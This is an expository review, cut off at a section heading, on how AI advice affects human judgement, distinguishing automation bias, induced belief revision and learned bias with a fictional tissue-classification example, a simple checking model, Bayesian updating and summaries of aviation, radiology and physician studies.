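# Automation bias, induced belief revision and learned bias in people who take AI advice

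## Three ways a machine's recommendation can change a judgement

Advice from a machine can affect a person's judgement in three ways: automation bias, induced belief revision and learned bias. Advice here means a recommendation or estimate about one particular case, such as a label on a scan, a risk score for a patient or a rating of a job applicant. In many settings a person makes the decision, and lawmakers count on that person to use what is good in the advice and reject what is bad. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires human supervision of AI in high-impact areas, but Vicente and Matute (2026) point out in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* that current legislation does not define adequate supervision.

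How well anyone can do this job depends partly on how the advice affects them. With automation bias, they stop examining the case and go along with the machine. With induced belief revision, they examine the case properly but still change their mind because of the advice. They may also develop a learned bias after working with the machine for a while, which affects their judgement in later cases where they get no advice. Any of these effects can help when the machine is right, but they cause problems when it is wrong, especially if it keeps making the same mistake.

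An earlier paper by the same two researchers, Vicente and Matute (2023), *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, supplies a convenient example. A clinician sits at a screen and classifies tissue samples, one at a time, as positive or negative for a disease. Each sample is a square of 2,500 cells, some dark and some light. More dark cells than light means positive; more light than dark means negative. The samples come in six mixtures, running from 80 per cent dark to 20 per cent dark, and above each sample stands a label from an AI system, "positive" or "negative". Over 60 samples, ten of each mixture, the label is right 50 times. All ten errors fall on one mixture, the samples with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light. By the rule these 40/60 samples are negative, and the AI labels every one of them positive. (The disease, the tissue and the AI are all fictitious, so nobody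 brings prior knowledge to the task.)

In this set-up, the clinician can see the evidence against the wrong label in the cells themselves, and the machine's errors follow a pattern. *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) uses "bias" to mean a systematic and recurrent error, with no ethical overtone, and stresses that people can learn such errors. Ten mistakes scattered at random over the 60 samples would mislead the clinician ten times but would not teach her a wrong rule.

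### What changes, and when it shows

Suppose a 40/60 sample comes up, the label reads "positive", and the clinician answers "positive".

The clinician may hardly have looked at the tissue. The labels have seemed fine so far, and reading one takes less effort than comparing two colours of cell, so she may have relied on the label instead. This is automation bias, which means relying on machine output instead of checking for oneself, so that available contrary information goes unnoticed or unused. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The term covers two kinds of mistake. The clinician's answer is a commission error, which means doing something wrong because the machine recommended it. If the system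 instead marked only suspicious samples, and she passed over a diseased one because it carried no mark, that would be an omission error, which means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. In both cases her checking has changed, and the time to observe that change is while she has the advice.

Alternatively, she may have checked the sample and found that the light cells seemed to be in a slight majority. But the AI had been right about nearly everything else, so she decided that she might have misjudged the mixture, and she now thinks the sample is positive. Although she checked, the advice changed her belief about the sample. Induced belief revision is this kind of change in what a person believes about a case after seeing advice on it. It can be detected by having her judge the same case again, either by asking for her answer before and after the label appears or by removing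 the label and asking what she thinks of the sample now. The revision is limited to that case and does not give her a new opinion about the next patient.

Learned bias is a systematic shift, acquired from earlier advice, in how a person judges cases on which they have seen no advice. The clinician has worked through all 60 samples with the AI when someone switches it off. A sample arrives from a new patient, again 40 per cent dark and 60 per cent light, and she calls it positive. There is no label on the screen and she has never had advice on this sample, so she can't have accepted a label without checking it, or changed her mind about this sample because of one. Instead, the earlier advice has changed how she judges samples of this kind.

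Researchers can look for learned bias by switching the machine off, or by tracking the answers people give before they see its advice on each case. Glickman and Sharot (2024), who use the term "learned bias" in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, consider people who answer, see the AI's answer and may then change their own. They distinguish switching after seeing the AI's answer from learned bias, in which people's first answers drift over time towards the AI's bias. Vicente and Matute call the effect "inheritance". Vicente and colleagues prefer "transmission", by analogy with disease, because the machine's error may change as it passes to the learner.

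| Effect | What changes | When it can be observed | In the tissue example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Checking | While advice is on the screen | She reads the label and barely looks at the cells |
| Induced belief revision | Belief about this case | When the person judges the same case again | She looks, weighs the label, and now thinks this sample is positive |
| Learned bias | The way the person judges cases in general | When the person judges new cases without advice | With the AI off, she calls a new patient's 40/60 sample positive |

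### Three literatures and a loose vocabulary

Each effect has its own research tradition, and this explains a good deal about why the terms fit together so badly.

Automation bias is a term from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines in places such as cockpits and control rooms. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) credits the term to Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who introduced it in the 1990s in work on pilots in simulated flight. People in these studies typically monitor instruments or alarms, often while doing other work, and miss an event they should have caught. A related term, complacency, roughly means being content and not looking closely enough. Researchers mostly treated complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed them together in *Complacency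 and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed a single account based on attention.

Belief revision comes from the psychology of advice taking, which began with human advisers. In the standard set-up, the judge-advisor system, a "judge" makes a first estimate, receives an estimate from an "advisor", and then gives a final one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the version now common in AI research, with a person as judge and an AI as advisor. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers. If a pathologist first estimates that 30 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, receives a machine estimate of 50 per cent and settles on 40, the weight of advice is 0.5. This measure shows how far the estimate moved but not how vigilant the judge was, such as whether they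 studied the image for five minutes or not at all.

Learned bias falls under the psychology of learning. Vicente and colleagues trace the idea that people can learn from competent machines to B. F. Skinner's writings of the late 1950s, and they add Albert Bandura's work on how learners copy behaviour they observe in others. They argue that trainees readily adopt the habits of anyone, or anything, with a reputation for expert performance. A diagnostic aid in daily use may have that reputation, even though it is not a tutor. Research on learned bias examines what people later do without the machine.

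"Induced belief revision" is best treated as a descriptive label, since most authors write of belief updating, advice taking or changed decisions. Vicente and colleagues do use the phrase when they write that bias transmission is "distinct from automation bias or induced belief revision", citing a 2024 case study by Kwong and colleagues among other sources. But Vicente and Matute (2026) describe the same case study as evidence of a persistent, unintended change in how a group of clinicians made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. That sounds much more like learned bias than a change of mind about one patient.

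The term "automation bias" has the opposite problem. It is so well established that researchers stretch it to cover neighbouring effects. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, count a case as automation bias when wrong advice overturns a judgement that was correct at first. Other medical researchers also use this criterion, which is clear and countable, but it covers a pathologist who carefully weighed the advice and was persuaded as well as one who accepted it without checking. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define automation bias as over-reliance on automated output combined with discounting of contradictory information, but they also apply the term when a chatbot shifts the opinions of people who write with its help. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a paper on automated target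 recognition, suggests automation bias as the reason users' general readiness to answer "yes" may come to match the machine's. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) probably uses the term most broadly. One sentence in it on automation bias covers all three effects, listing excessive weight on recommendations, reduced verification and the inheritance of system errors.

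"Over-reliance" is an even looser term. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* uses it for any acceptance of incorrect AI advice, whatever the cause, while *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats it as an umbrella term and lists automation bias as one proposed mechanism. Only the narrow sense of automation bias, in which the person's checking has changed, helps to tell the effects apart.

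### Following wrong advice can be reasonable

The three effects are often not failings of the person, or not obviously so. Suppose the clinician is tired and working fast, and would get 45 of the 60 samples right on her own. If she copies the label every time, she gets 50 right and makes ten mistakes instead of fifteen. Yet each of those ten, taken alone, looks like blind trust in a machine that was plainly wrong.

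Alberdi and colleagues call this "normative reliance", meaning reliance that fits a rational way of deciding. Their case is mammography, where a tool marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays for an expert reader. If the tool seldom misses a cancer, the reader correctly learns that an unmarked image is probably clear and spends less time searching it. When the tool does miss a cancer, the reader tends to miss it too. Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "complacency" for such cases because it implies the operator is at fault, when the cause may be the tool or a sensible decision to save effort for other work.

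The same defence extends to the other two effects. Vicente and Matute hold that health professionals should treat AI advice as one more piece of evidence. Anyone who does so will sometimes replace a correct belief with a wrong one, because good evidence is sometimes misleading. Bayes' rule determines how much the evidence should change a belief. Rosbach and colleagues give a rule of thumb from the advice-taking literature that moving about halfway towards advice is generally rational when it is well intentioned and independent of one's own first estimate. Glickman and Sharot remark that learning an AI's bias "can be considered perfectly rational" if people perceive the AI as superior to humans.

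This defence has limits. In the tissue example, the label's record of 50 right out of 60 combines 50 out of 50 on five of the mixtures with none out of ten on the sixth. Someone who knew this would follow the label on the first five and reverse it on the sixth. The clinician doesn't know it, and unless somebody tells her afterwards which answers were correct, she can find out only by looking at the cells. So whether it is reasonable for her to copy the label depends mostly on how much time and effort looking takes. In this task it takes little and the rule is decisive, so the copying is hard to excuse unless she is badly pressed for time. With a faint shadow on a mammogram, looking may take a great deal of time and effort and still not settle the question.

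A reasonable policy can also concentrate its errors on certain patients. Alberdi and colleagues warn that a medical aid might lower the risk for the average patient but raise it for the average patient of a certain age or ethnic group. If the clinician copies every label, patients with 40/60 tissue get a wrong result every time, even if her overall score is good.

### What one wrong answer leaves open

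The single "positive" on a 40/60 sample with the label on the screen could have several causes, and the recorded answer would be the same for each. The clinician may have skipped the cells, or studied them and let the label persuade her. She may have worked with the AI for so long that she would have said "positive" even without the label. She may also have complied, giving the recommended answer while still believing the sample is negative, perhaps because she expects to answer for any disagreement with the machine. Finally, 40/60 is among the harder mixtures, so she may have misjudged it, as she might have done without any AI.

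Alberdi and colleagues make the corresponding point about omission errors. A reader who fails to act on a cancer that the tool did not mark may have cut the search short, or may have found the suspicious area and taken the missing mark as a reason to dismiss it, a use the tool's designers never intended. Readers also cannot recall every woman for further tests, so if the tool prompts more recalls, they may demand stronger signs before recalling anyone without a prompt. None of these explanations requires much trust in the tool. Requiring readers to record a provisional decision before they see the marks might help with the shortened search, but would do little if the main cause were a higher threshold for recall.

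Counting errors is therefore not enough to separate the effects, and what an experimenter can learn depends on when the advice appears. In what Vicente and colleagues call a concurrent protocol, the label and the sample appear together. The clinician never commits to an answer of her own, so no one can tell whether her belief about the sample changed. In a human-first protocol, she answers, sees the advice and answers again. This makes any change visible, but answering first also requires her to examine the sample, so the lapse in checking may never occur. Neither protocol reveals much about learned bias unless she also judges new cases before seeing any advice on them, or without any, and is compared with a group that never had the AI. Even then, the cause of errors that persist without the advice is uncertain. Vicente and Matute allow that people may have learned the machine's bias, or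 may only be slow to resume the effortful work that the labels had spared them.

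## Automation bias: how checking lapses

Checking a machine's advice takes time and attention, and if the machine is good, most checks only confirm the advice. Automation bias develops from this. Before acting on the advice, a person may inspect all of the raw information, such as a whole tissue sample, glance at it, or not look at all. People seldom choose how much to inspect deliberately. After a long run of cases in which they find no mistakes, they inspect less. They still find no mistakes, so experience gives them no reason to return to their earlier habits. Eventually the machine makes a mistake on a case the person has barely examined, and the person misses it.

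Complacency is the middle step in this sequence, when people check the machine's advice less. It can go on for months without harm if the machine is right. When the machine is wrong, the harm comes as an omission or commission error. Someone who has never made either error may be just as complacent as a colleague who has made several, but may have had a more reliable machine.

### A model of checking

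A small model helps to work out how much gets through. Suppose a person checks a share *q* of cases and, when checking, still misses a share *m* of the machine's errors. Wrong advice passes if the person doesn't check, which happens in a share 1 − *q* of cases, or if the person checks and misses the error, which happens in a share *qm*. The rate at which wrong advice passes is therefore

(1 − *q*) + *qm*.

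Suppose a person checks 70 per cent of wrong recommendations (*q* = 0.7) and misses the error in 10 per cent of those they check (*m* = 0.1). Of 100 wrong recommendations, 30 are never checked and 7 are checked but missed, so 37 per cent get through. Raising *q* to 0.8 would reduce this to 28 per cent, while halving *m* would reduce it only to 33.5 per cent. Even if the person checked every case, 10 per cent would get through.

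The same model can include the cost of checking. If the machine errs in a share *e* of cases, a check prevents a wrong result with probability *e*(1 − *m*), so it is worth making only if it costs less than that probability times the loss from an error. With *m* still at 0.1, a check is worth up to 5.4 per cent of the loss when the machine is wrong 6 per cent of the time, but only up to 0.9 per cent when it is wrong 1 per cent of the time. A person who weighs the costs sensibly will therefore check less as the machine gets better.

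Suppose *q* falls from 0.7 to 0.1 as a result. The share of wrong advice that passes rises from 37 to 91 per cent, yet the number of errors that get through in 1,000 cases falls from about 22 to about 9, because the machine makes far fewer errors. Patients are better off on average, but the person now catches too few of the remaining errors to be a reliable safeguard.

### The flight simulations

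In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and Heers reported one of the founding experiments on automation bias. Pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most of the dials, flew simulated scenarios designed to allow omission and commission errors. When they described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that were absent.

The group had been assuming that automation itself makes people less vigilant. But people also miss things on ordinary instruments, so Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran a direct comparison, published in 1999. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students, each alone at a computer, "flew" eight trials of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft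 passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. If they missed a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds.

There were 100 such events. Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which displayed a message when an event occurred and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong recommendations on six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the map and gauges were always right.

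| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3 per cent of the same events on the same gauges. The students with the aid also followed nearly two-thirds of its wrong recommendations, and 23 per cent of these students followed all six. Aviation Today (2000) wrote that the disparity between the groups "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Still, the students with the aid did better overall, because it helped them on the many events it handled correctly. Whether such an aid is worth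 having depends on which events it gets wrong and how much harm those errors do.

The checking model gives a rough estimate of how often the students with the aid checked. If they were as accurate as the other students whenever they looked (*m* = 0.03), a miss rate of 41 per cent means that they were watching for about 61 per cent of the unannounced events. On the same assumption, they checked only about 36 per cent of the wrong recommendations. This seems odd, since a message about a particular gauge shows where to look. Perhaps having a ready-made response, and only ten seconds to use it, made looking seem unnecessary.

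Excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain much of this. On average, the students thought it announced about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who thought it failed more often made somewhat fewer errors. (Skitka's text describes the opposite correlation and treats it as a puzzle, but the negative signs in the results fit the description given here.) A sense of shared responsibility predicted errors better. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they answered this question after the flights, so some of them may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

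If sharing responsibility with a machine weakens checking, sharing it with another person might do the same. Psychologists call the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone "social loafing". Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring. Adding a second person made no measurable difference. Across all conditions, the average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six.

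Two independent checkers who each let 37 per cent of errors pass should together let through only about 14 per cent. The pairs did nothing of the kind, so their lapses must have overlapped, or each must have left the checking to the other. (The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so they were hardly idle observers.)

### Failing to look and failing to see

In the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed in 2010, people missed automation failures mainly when they were also doing other tasks by hand. On their account, operators have limited attention and shift it from the automated task to the manual ones. Each uneventful hour makes this seem more sensible, while noticing a failure leads operators to shift some attention back. The review found this pattern in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

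They also distinguished never consulting the information that would expose an error from looking at that information, on a gauge or a screen, without taking it in. Some participants in simulated control rooms opened every reading they needed to reject a wrong diagnosis and accepted it anyway. The pilots who remembered cues that had never been there may have had a similar problem, if they saw what the automation had led them to expect.

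In the model, failing to look lowers *q*, and looking without registering the reading raises *m*. Skitka's students could have missed 41 per cent of events by checking the gauges with full attention for only 61 per cent of them, or by glancing at every gauge and failing to register 41 per cent of the changes. Counts of button presses would be the same in both cases. An instruction to look at the gauges would help in the first case but do little in the second.

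Skitka also suggests that commission errors may occur when people notice the contrary information but discount it in favour of the automated message. Someone who does this has checked and then decided which source to believe, which is closer to belief revision than to a lapse in checking.

### Medical images with the advice already on them

Much of the recent research on advice that is on the screen from the start has been in medical imaging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested radiologists with different levels of experience. According to Health Imaging, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, after being shown a suggested category from what they took to be an AI system.

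Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, moderately experienced readers gave the right category only 24.8 per cent of the time. Very experienced readers were right 45.5 per cent of the time, a drop of more than 36 points. These are large effects, but we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the readers had stopped examining the images or had examined them and deferred to the suggestion.

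AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI missed the cancer. On these cases the readers also fixated less often and for shorter periods. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, appears to report the same study and describes the readers as ten specialists from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. Ten readers is a small sample, but eye tracking is a very direct way to observe reduced inspection.

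A smaller experiment seems to show the opposite. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays twice, first with boxes marking suspected lesions and then, at least two weeks later, without them. With the boxes on screen, the radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer per image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. But the main analysis included only images on which a box correctly marked a real lesion. Someone who studies a marked spot carefully may still neglect the unmarked parts of another image, where an omission error would occur.

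One of the three radiologists seems to have done this. On the 12 images that contained an unmarked lesion and no misleading box, this reader was right on 2 with the AI display and on 8 without it. The other two did slightly better with the display than without. The same reader was also by far the fastest, with a median of 5.2 seconds per marked image compared with 13 to 15 for the others, and covered the least of the lungs. The three readers differed so much that an average doesn't describe any of them very well.

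Gommers, Verboom and colleagues studied mammography in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. According to Matsumoto and colleagues' summary, radiologists with AI support looked longer at the lesions, covered less of the breast overall and became more accurate. Narrower inspection can therefore accompany better results if the AI directs attention to the right places, but it becomes dangerous when the AI misses something elsewhere.

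### Doctors with a faulty chatbot

A chatbot gives reasons as well as a label, and doctors can usually choose whether to consult it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

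The physicians given faulty recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9 per cent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The first group put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the second. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap in first-choice diagnoses on the cases with errors was about 29 points. Because the researchers planted the errors, the result doesn't depend on how often that particular model makes mistakes.

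However, the comparison group had error-free AI advice, and no group worked without AI. Part of the gap may therefore come from correct advice helping the comparison group, rather than from errors harming the other group. The trial also can't distinguish physicians who skipped their own analysis from those who read a fluent but mistaken argument and found it convincing. It is good evidence that wrong advice leads trained doctors to worse diagnoses, but weaker evidence that it does so by stopping them from checking. A 2026 trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again planted errors in three of six cases, this time with ChatGPT-5.1, to test a remedy.

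Older clinical software had similar effects. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, in which wrong output from decision-support systems made an incorrect clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely.

### When disagreeing costs more

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the recent experiments, varied how much work it took to disagree with an AI. The 2,784 participants, all online workers, checked greenhouse gas figures that the AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They saw each figure with a table and judged whether it was correct. Half only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the other half also had to find and enter the right one.

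As expected, the participants with the extra work flagged fewer figures and let more wrong ones stand. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68 per cent against 66 in the raw results, with no difference once the researchers controlled for other factors). The extra work made disagreeing take more effort, and it seems to have made people more reluctant to object, whether or not the objection was justified. This doesn't mean they looked less carefully.

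Another result does not fit the idea that people check an AI less after it has performed reliably. Some participants first saw three correct AI figures and others first saw three wrong ones, but the two groups handled the next seven no differently. Three cases may be too few to form or break a habit. Participants' existing attitudes mattered more, since those who viewed AI favourably overlooked more of its errors.

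The experiment also shows that people sometimes accept errors even after checking. Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented numbers, but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. They couldn't know which kind of error a screen contained before looking, so *q* should be about the same for both. Leaving lucky guesses aside, they must have checked at least 82 per cent of screens to catch that many of the first kind, so people who did check still missed between 62 and 69 per cent of the rule-based errors. Most of them probably lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong, and would have struggled with those tables without any AI.

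### Expertise, workload and accountability

Expertise helped in Dratsch and colleagues' results, although even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern across experiments. Five of the studies that reported automation bias used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who are paid by the task and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Three that gave domain experts realistic work found much weaker evidence of it, and the four studies that found none all used experts on suitable tasks. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly.

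That can't be the whole explanation, because the NHS readers were experts at their usual task and missed far more cancers when the AI missed them. Mosier and colleagues also found experienced pilots more prone to omission errors. Skill and vigilance probably have separate effects. Experts who look are less likely to miss the error, which lowers *m*, but those who have spent years with dependable equipment may look less often, which lowers *q*, so they could catch more errors or fewer overall. Training in AI is different from expertise in the task, and the Pakistani trial supports Alberdi and colleagues' warning that training, a favoured response to over-reliance, does not address all its causes.

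Some people instead reject good advice. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), six of eight readers said they had little trust in the AI. The more experienced readers became faster with assistance but still searched the image in their established way, while novices relied more on the guidance of a structured report template. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which asked for a first answer before showing any advice, West Point cadets switched to a wrong recommendation less often than members of the public (3.9 against 9.0 per cent). Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

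The evidence on workload does not fit the attention account neatly. Rosbach and colleagues describe the findings on time pressure as ambiguous, and suspect that its influence depends on the task. Skitka's results also fit the account poorly. If the aid had freed attention for the joystick task, the students who had it should have tracked the target better, but they did not, and they found the work no easier. They certainly watched the gauges less, but these results do not show where their attention went.

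Feeling accountable seems to matter more than being held accountable by others. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Perhaps conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments, in which case making others feel responsible would change little. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also had no meaningful effect, though the bonus was only 0.75 pounds.

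### When the advice is taken away

If lapsed checking is the only problem, the extra errors should stop once the advice is gone and the person looks at the case again. If the clinician compares the dark and light cells in her 40/60 samples with the label covered, her errors should fall to her unaided level.

Matsumoto and colleagues' fastest reader behaved much as this predicts. On the 12 images with unmarked lesions, this reader got 2 right with the boxes and 8 without them. On another 12 that had no lesion but a misleading box, the score rose from 2 to 7 when the boxes were removed. These results come from one reader and 24 images, and the unassisted session always came second, so practice may have contributed. The improvement also doesn't prove that the original errors were lapses in checking, because a reader who had been persuaded by the boxes would probably have forgotten them after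 two weeks and judged the images afresh.

The prediction is more precise for new cases. Someone who erred only because they didn't check the AI's advice should judge a new patient's 40/60 sample normally with the AI switched off, provided they go back to examining the cells.

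## Induced belief revision: advice treated as evidence

If the AI is usually right, its "positive" label on a tissue sample is evidence of disease, much as a second pathologist's opinion would be. A clinician can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the label should change her belief. She needs to know how likely disease seemed beforehand, how often the AI labels diseased samples positive, and how often it labels healthy samples positive.

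Suppose she has looked at a sample and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of disease. This time the AI's mistakes don't all fall on one mixture. It is right 80 per cent of the time on both kinds of sample, so it labels 80 per cent of diseased samples positive, and 20 per cent of healthy ones. Of 100 samples that look like this one to her, 30 are diseased, and the AI labels 24 of those positive. The other 70 are healthy, and it labels 14 of those positive. A positive label therefore goes with disease in 24 cases out of 38, and her belief should rise to about 63 per cent:

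P(disease | positive) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. She starts at 3 to 7. The AI is four times as likely to give a positive label to a diseased sample as to a healthy one (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Multiplying her odds by this "likelihood ratio" gives 12 to 7, which is again 63 per cent. A negative label would divide her odds by four and lower her estimate to about 10 per cent.

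She first thought the sample was probably healthy, and she now thinks it is probably diseased. In 14 of the 38 cases the sample is healthy, so her new judgement is incorrect, although she has done nothing wrong. Rosbach and colleagues would count all 14 as automation bias, because their definition covers every case in which wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement.

### When the AI uses the same evidence

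The calculation above treats the label as fresh evidence, which it often isn't, because the AI and the clinician work from the same image. Suppose her estimate is as high as 30 per cent because of a dark streak in the sample, and the AI also reacts to streaks. Among samples with a streak, it labels 90 per cent of the diseased ones positive, but also 60 per cent of the healthy ones. (It can still label 80 per cent of each kind correctly overall, provided that few healthy samples have a streak.) The likelihood ratio is now 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, so her belief should rise only to 39 per cent.

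If the AI reacted only to the streak, it would label every streaked sample positive, diseased or not. The ratio would be 1 and she should stay at 30 per cent. She has already counted the streak, so moving to 63 per cent would count it twice. She needs to know how often the AI gives a positive label to diseased and healthy samples *that look the same to her*, and she can't work that out from its overall accuracy.

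This argument assumes that she interpreted the streak correctly. People misread images, and an AI may read the same image better. Suppose half of all samples are diseased, and the clinician reads 70 per cent of both diseased and healthy samples correctly, while the AI reads 80 per cent of each correctly. A sample that she reads as negative then has a 30 per cent chance of disease, as before. The table compares an AI whose mistakes are unrelated to hers with one that tends to misread the same samples.

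| | Unrelated mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% of samples | 65% |
| Only the clinician right | 14% | 5% |
| Only the AI right | 24% | 15% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 15% |
| Chance of disease when both read "positive" | 90% | 81% |
| Chance of disease when she reads "negative" and the AI "positive" | 63% | 75% |

When the clinician and the AI make many of the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because they are often wrong together. Disagreement is stronger evidence that the clinician is wrong, at least with these numbers, because she is right and the AI wrong on only a few samples. A clinician who ignores the overlap will be too confident when the AI agrees with her and too reluctant to change her mind when it disagrees.

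Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found signs of such neglect in 2023, when they studied how radiologists judged X-rays with AI assistance. According to the summary in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), a loosened version of Bayes' rule described the radiologists' beliefs better than several rival models, once the researchers assumed that the radiologists ignored the dependence between the AI's information and their own. The radiologists also gave the AI's information too little weight relative to what they already believed. Agarwal and colleagues called this "automation neglect", and it is nearly the opposite of automation bias.

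### Measuring how far people move

Most experiments on advice taking use numerical estimates instead of labels, and calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a person first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 46, the weight is 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

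The right weight to give an AI's advice depends on how accurate the person's and the AI's estimates are, so a weight of 0.3 may be too low for one AI and too high for another. If neither estimate is systematically too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is the person's average squared error divided by the sum of the two average squared errors. For a person who is typically off by 20 points and an AI that is typically off by 10, this is 400 ÷ (400 + 100), or 0.8. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, which matches the rule of thumb about moving halfway.

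The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the calculation then divides by zero. Analysts have to leave these cases out, so they lose any evidence of how agreement affects people. When the advice is close to the first estimate, small revisions can produce large or negative weights. After advice of 60, someone who moves from 58 to 62 gets a weight of 2, and someone who moves from 58 to 57 gets −0.5. A few such cases can distort an average.

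Averages also hide differences between people. An average of 0.3 could mean that everybody moved 30 per cent of the way towards the advice, or that 30 per cent of people copied it and the rest ignored it. In the second case, nobody weighed the advice against their own estimate.

Regression to the mean is a less obvious problem, because it can look like the influence of advice. Suppose a person's first estimate of 40 was low even by their own standards, perhaps because they had looked at an untypical corner of the image. If they tried again without advice, they would say 44. With advice of 60 they say 46, which gives a weight of 0.3, but four of the six points would have come from the second attempt alone. Unusual first answers tend to be followed by more typical ones, and advice often lies in the same direction. A control group that answers twice without advice shows how much of this drift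 to subtract. Without this control group, the absolute level of the weight is doubtful, but comparing groups randomly assigned to two advisers is safer because both groups should drift equally.

Labels cause a further difficulty, because "positive" isn't a number. An analyst could treat it as advice of 100 per cent, but then a perfect Bayesian's weight on the advice would vary with their initial belief. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and shares no evidence with the person, the correct moves are from 10 to 31 per cent, from 30 to 63 and from 90 to 97, which give weights of 0.23, 0.47 and 0.73. The same person, using the same advice correctly, would look about three times as receptive when starting from 90 per cent as from 10.

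Advice can change a person's beliefs without changing their final estimate. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes an experiment in which 440 people received a computer recommendation that disagreed with their own judgement. Their confidence fell, and it fell further among those who rejected the advice. Confidence is part of belief, but anyone who keeps their original answer has a weight of zero, even if they have become less confident in it.

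Advice can also create a belief where there was none. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions, designed so that the AI's advice was wrong, and could always decline to answer. With access to the AI, participants almost stopped declining, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared unrequested. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI, and were nearly twice as confident. Rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones made them more cautious, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. The weight of advice can't describe someone who goes from "I don't know" to a confident wrong answer, because there is no first estimate to put into the formula.

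### What people do with a label

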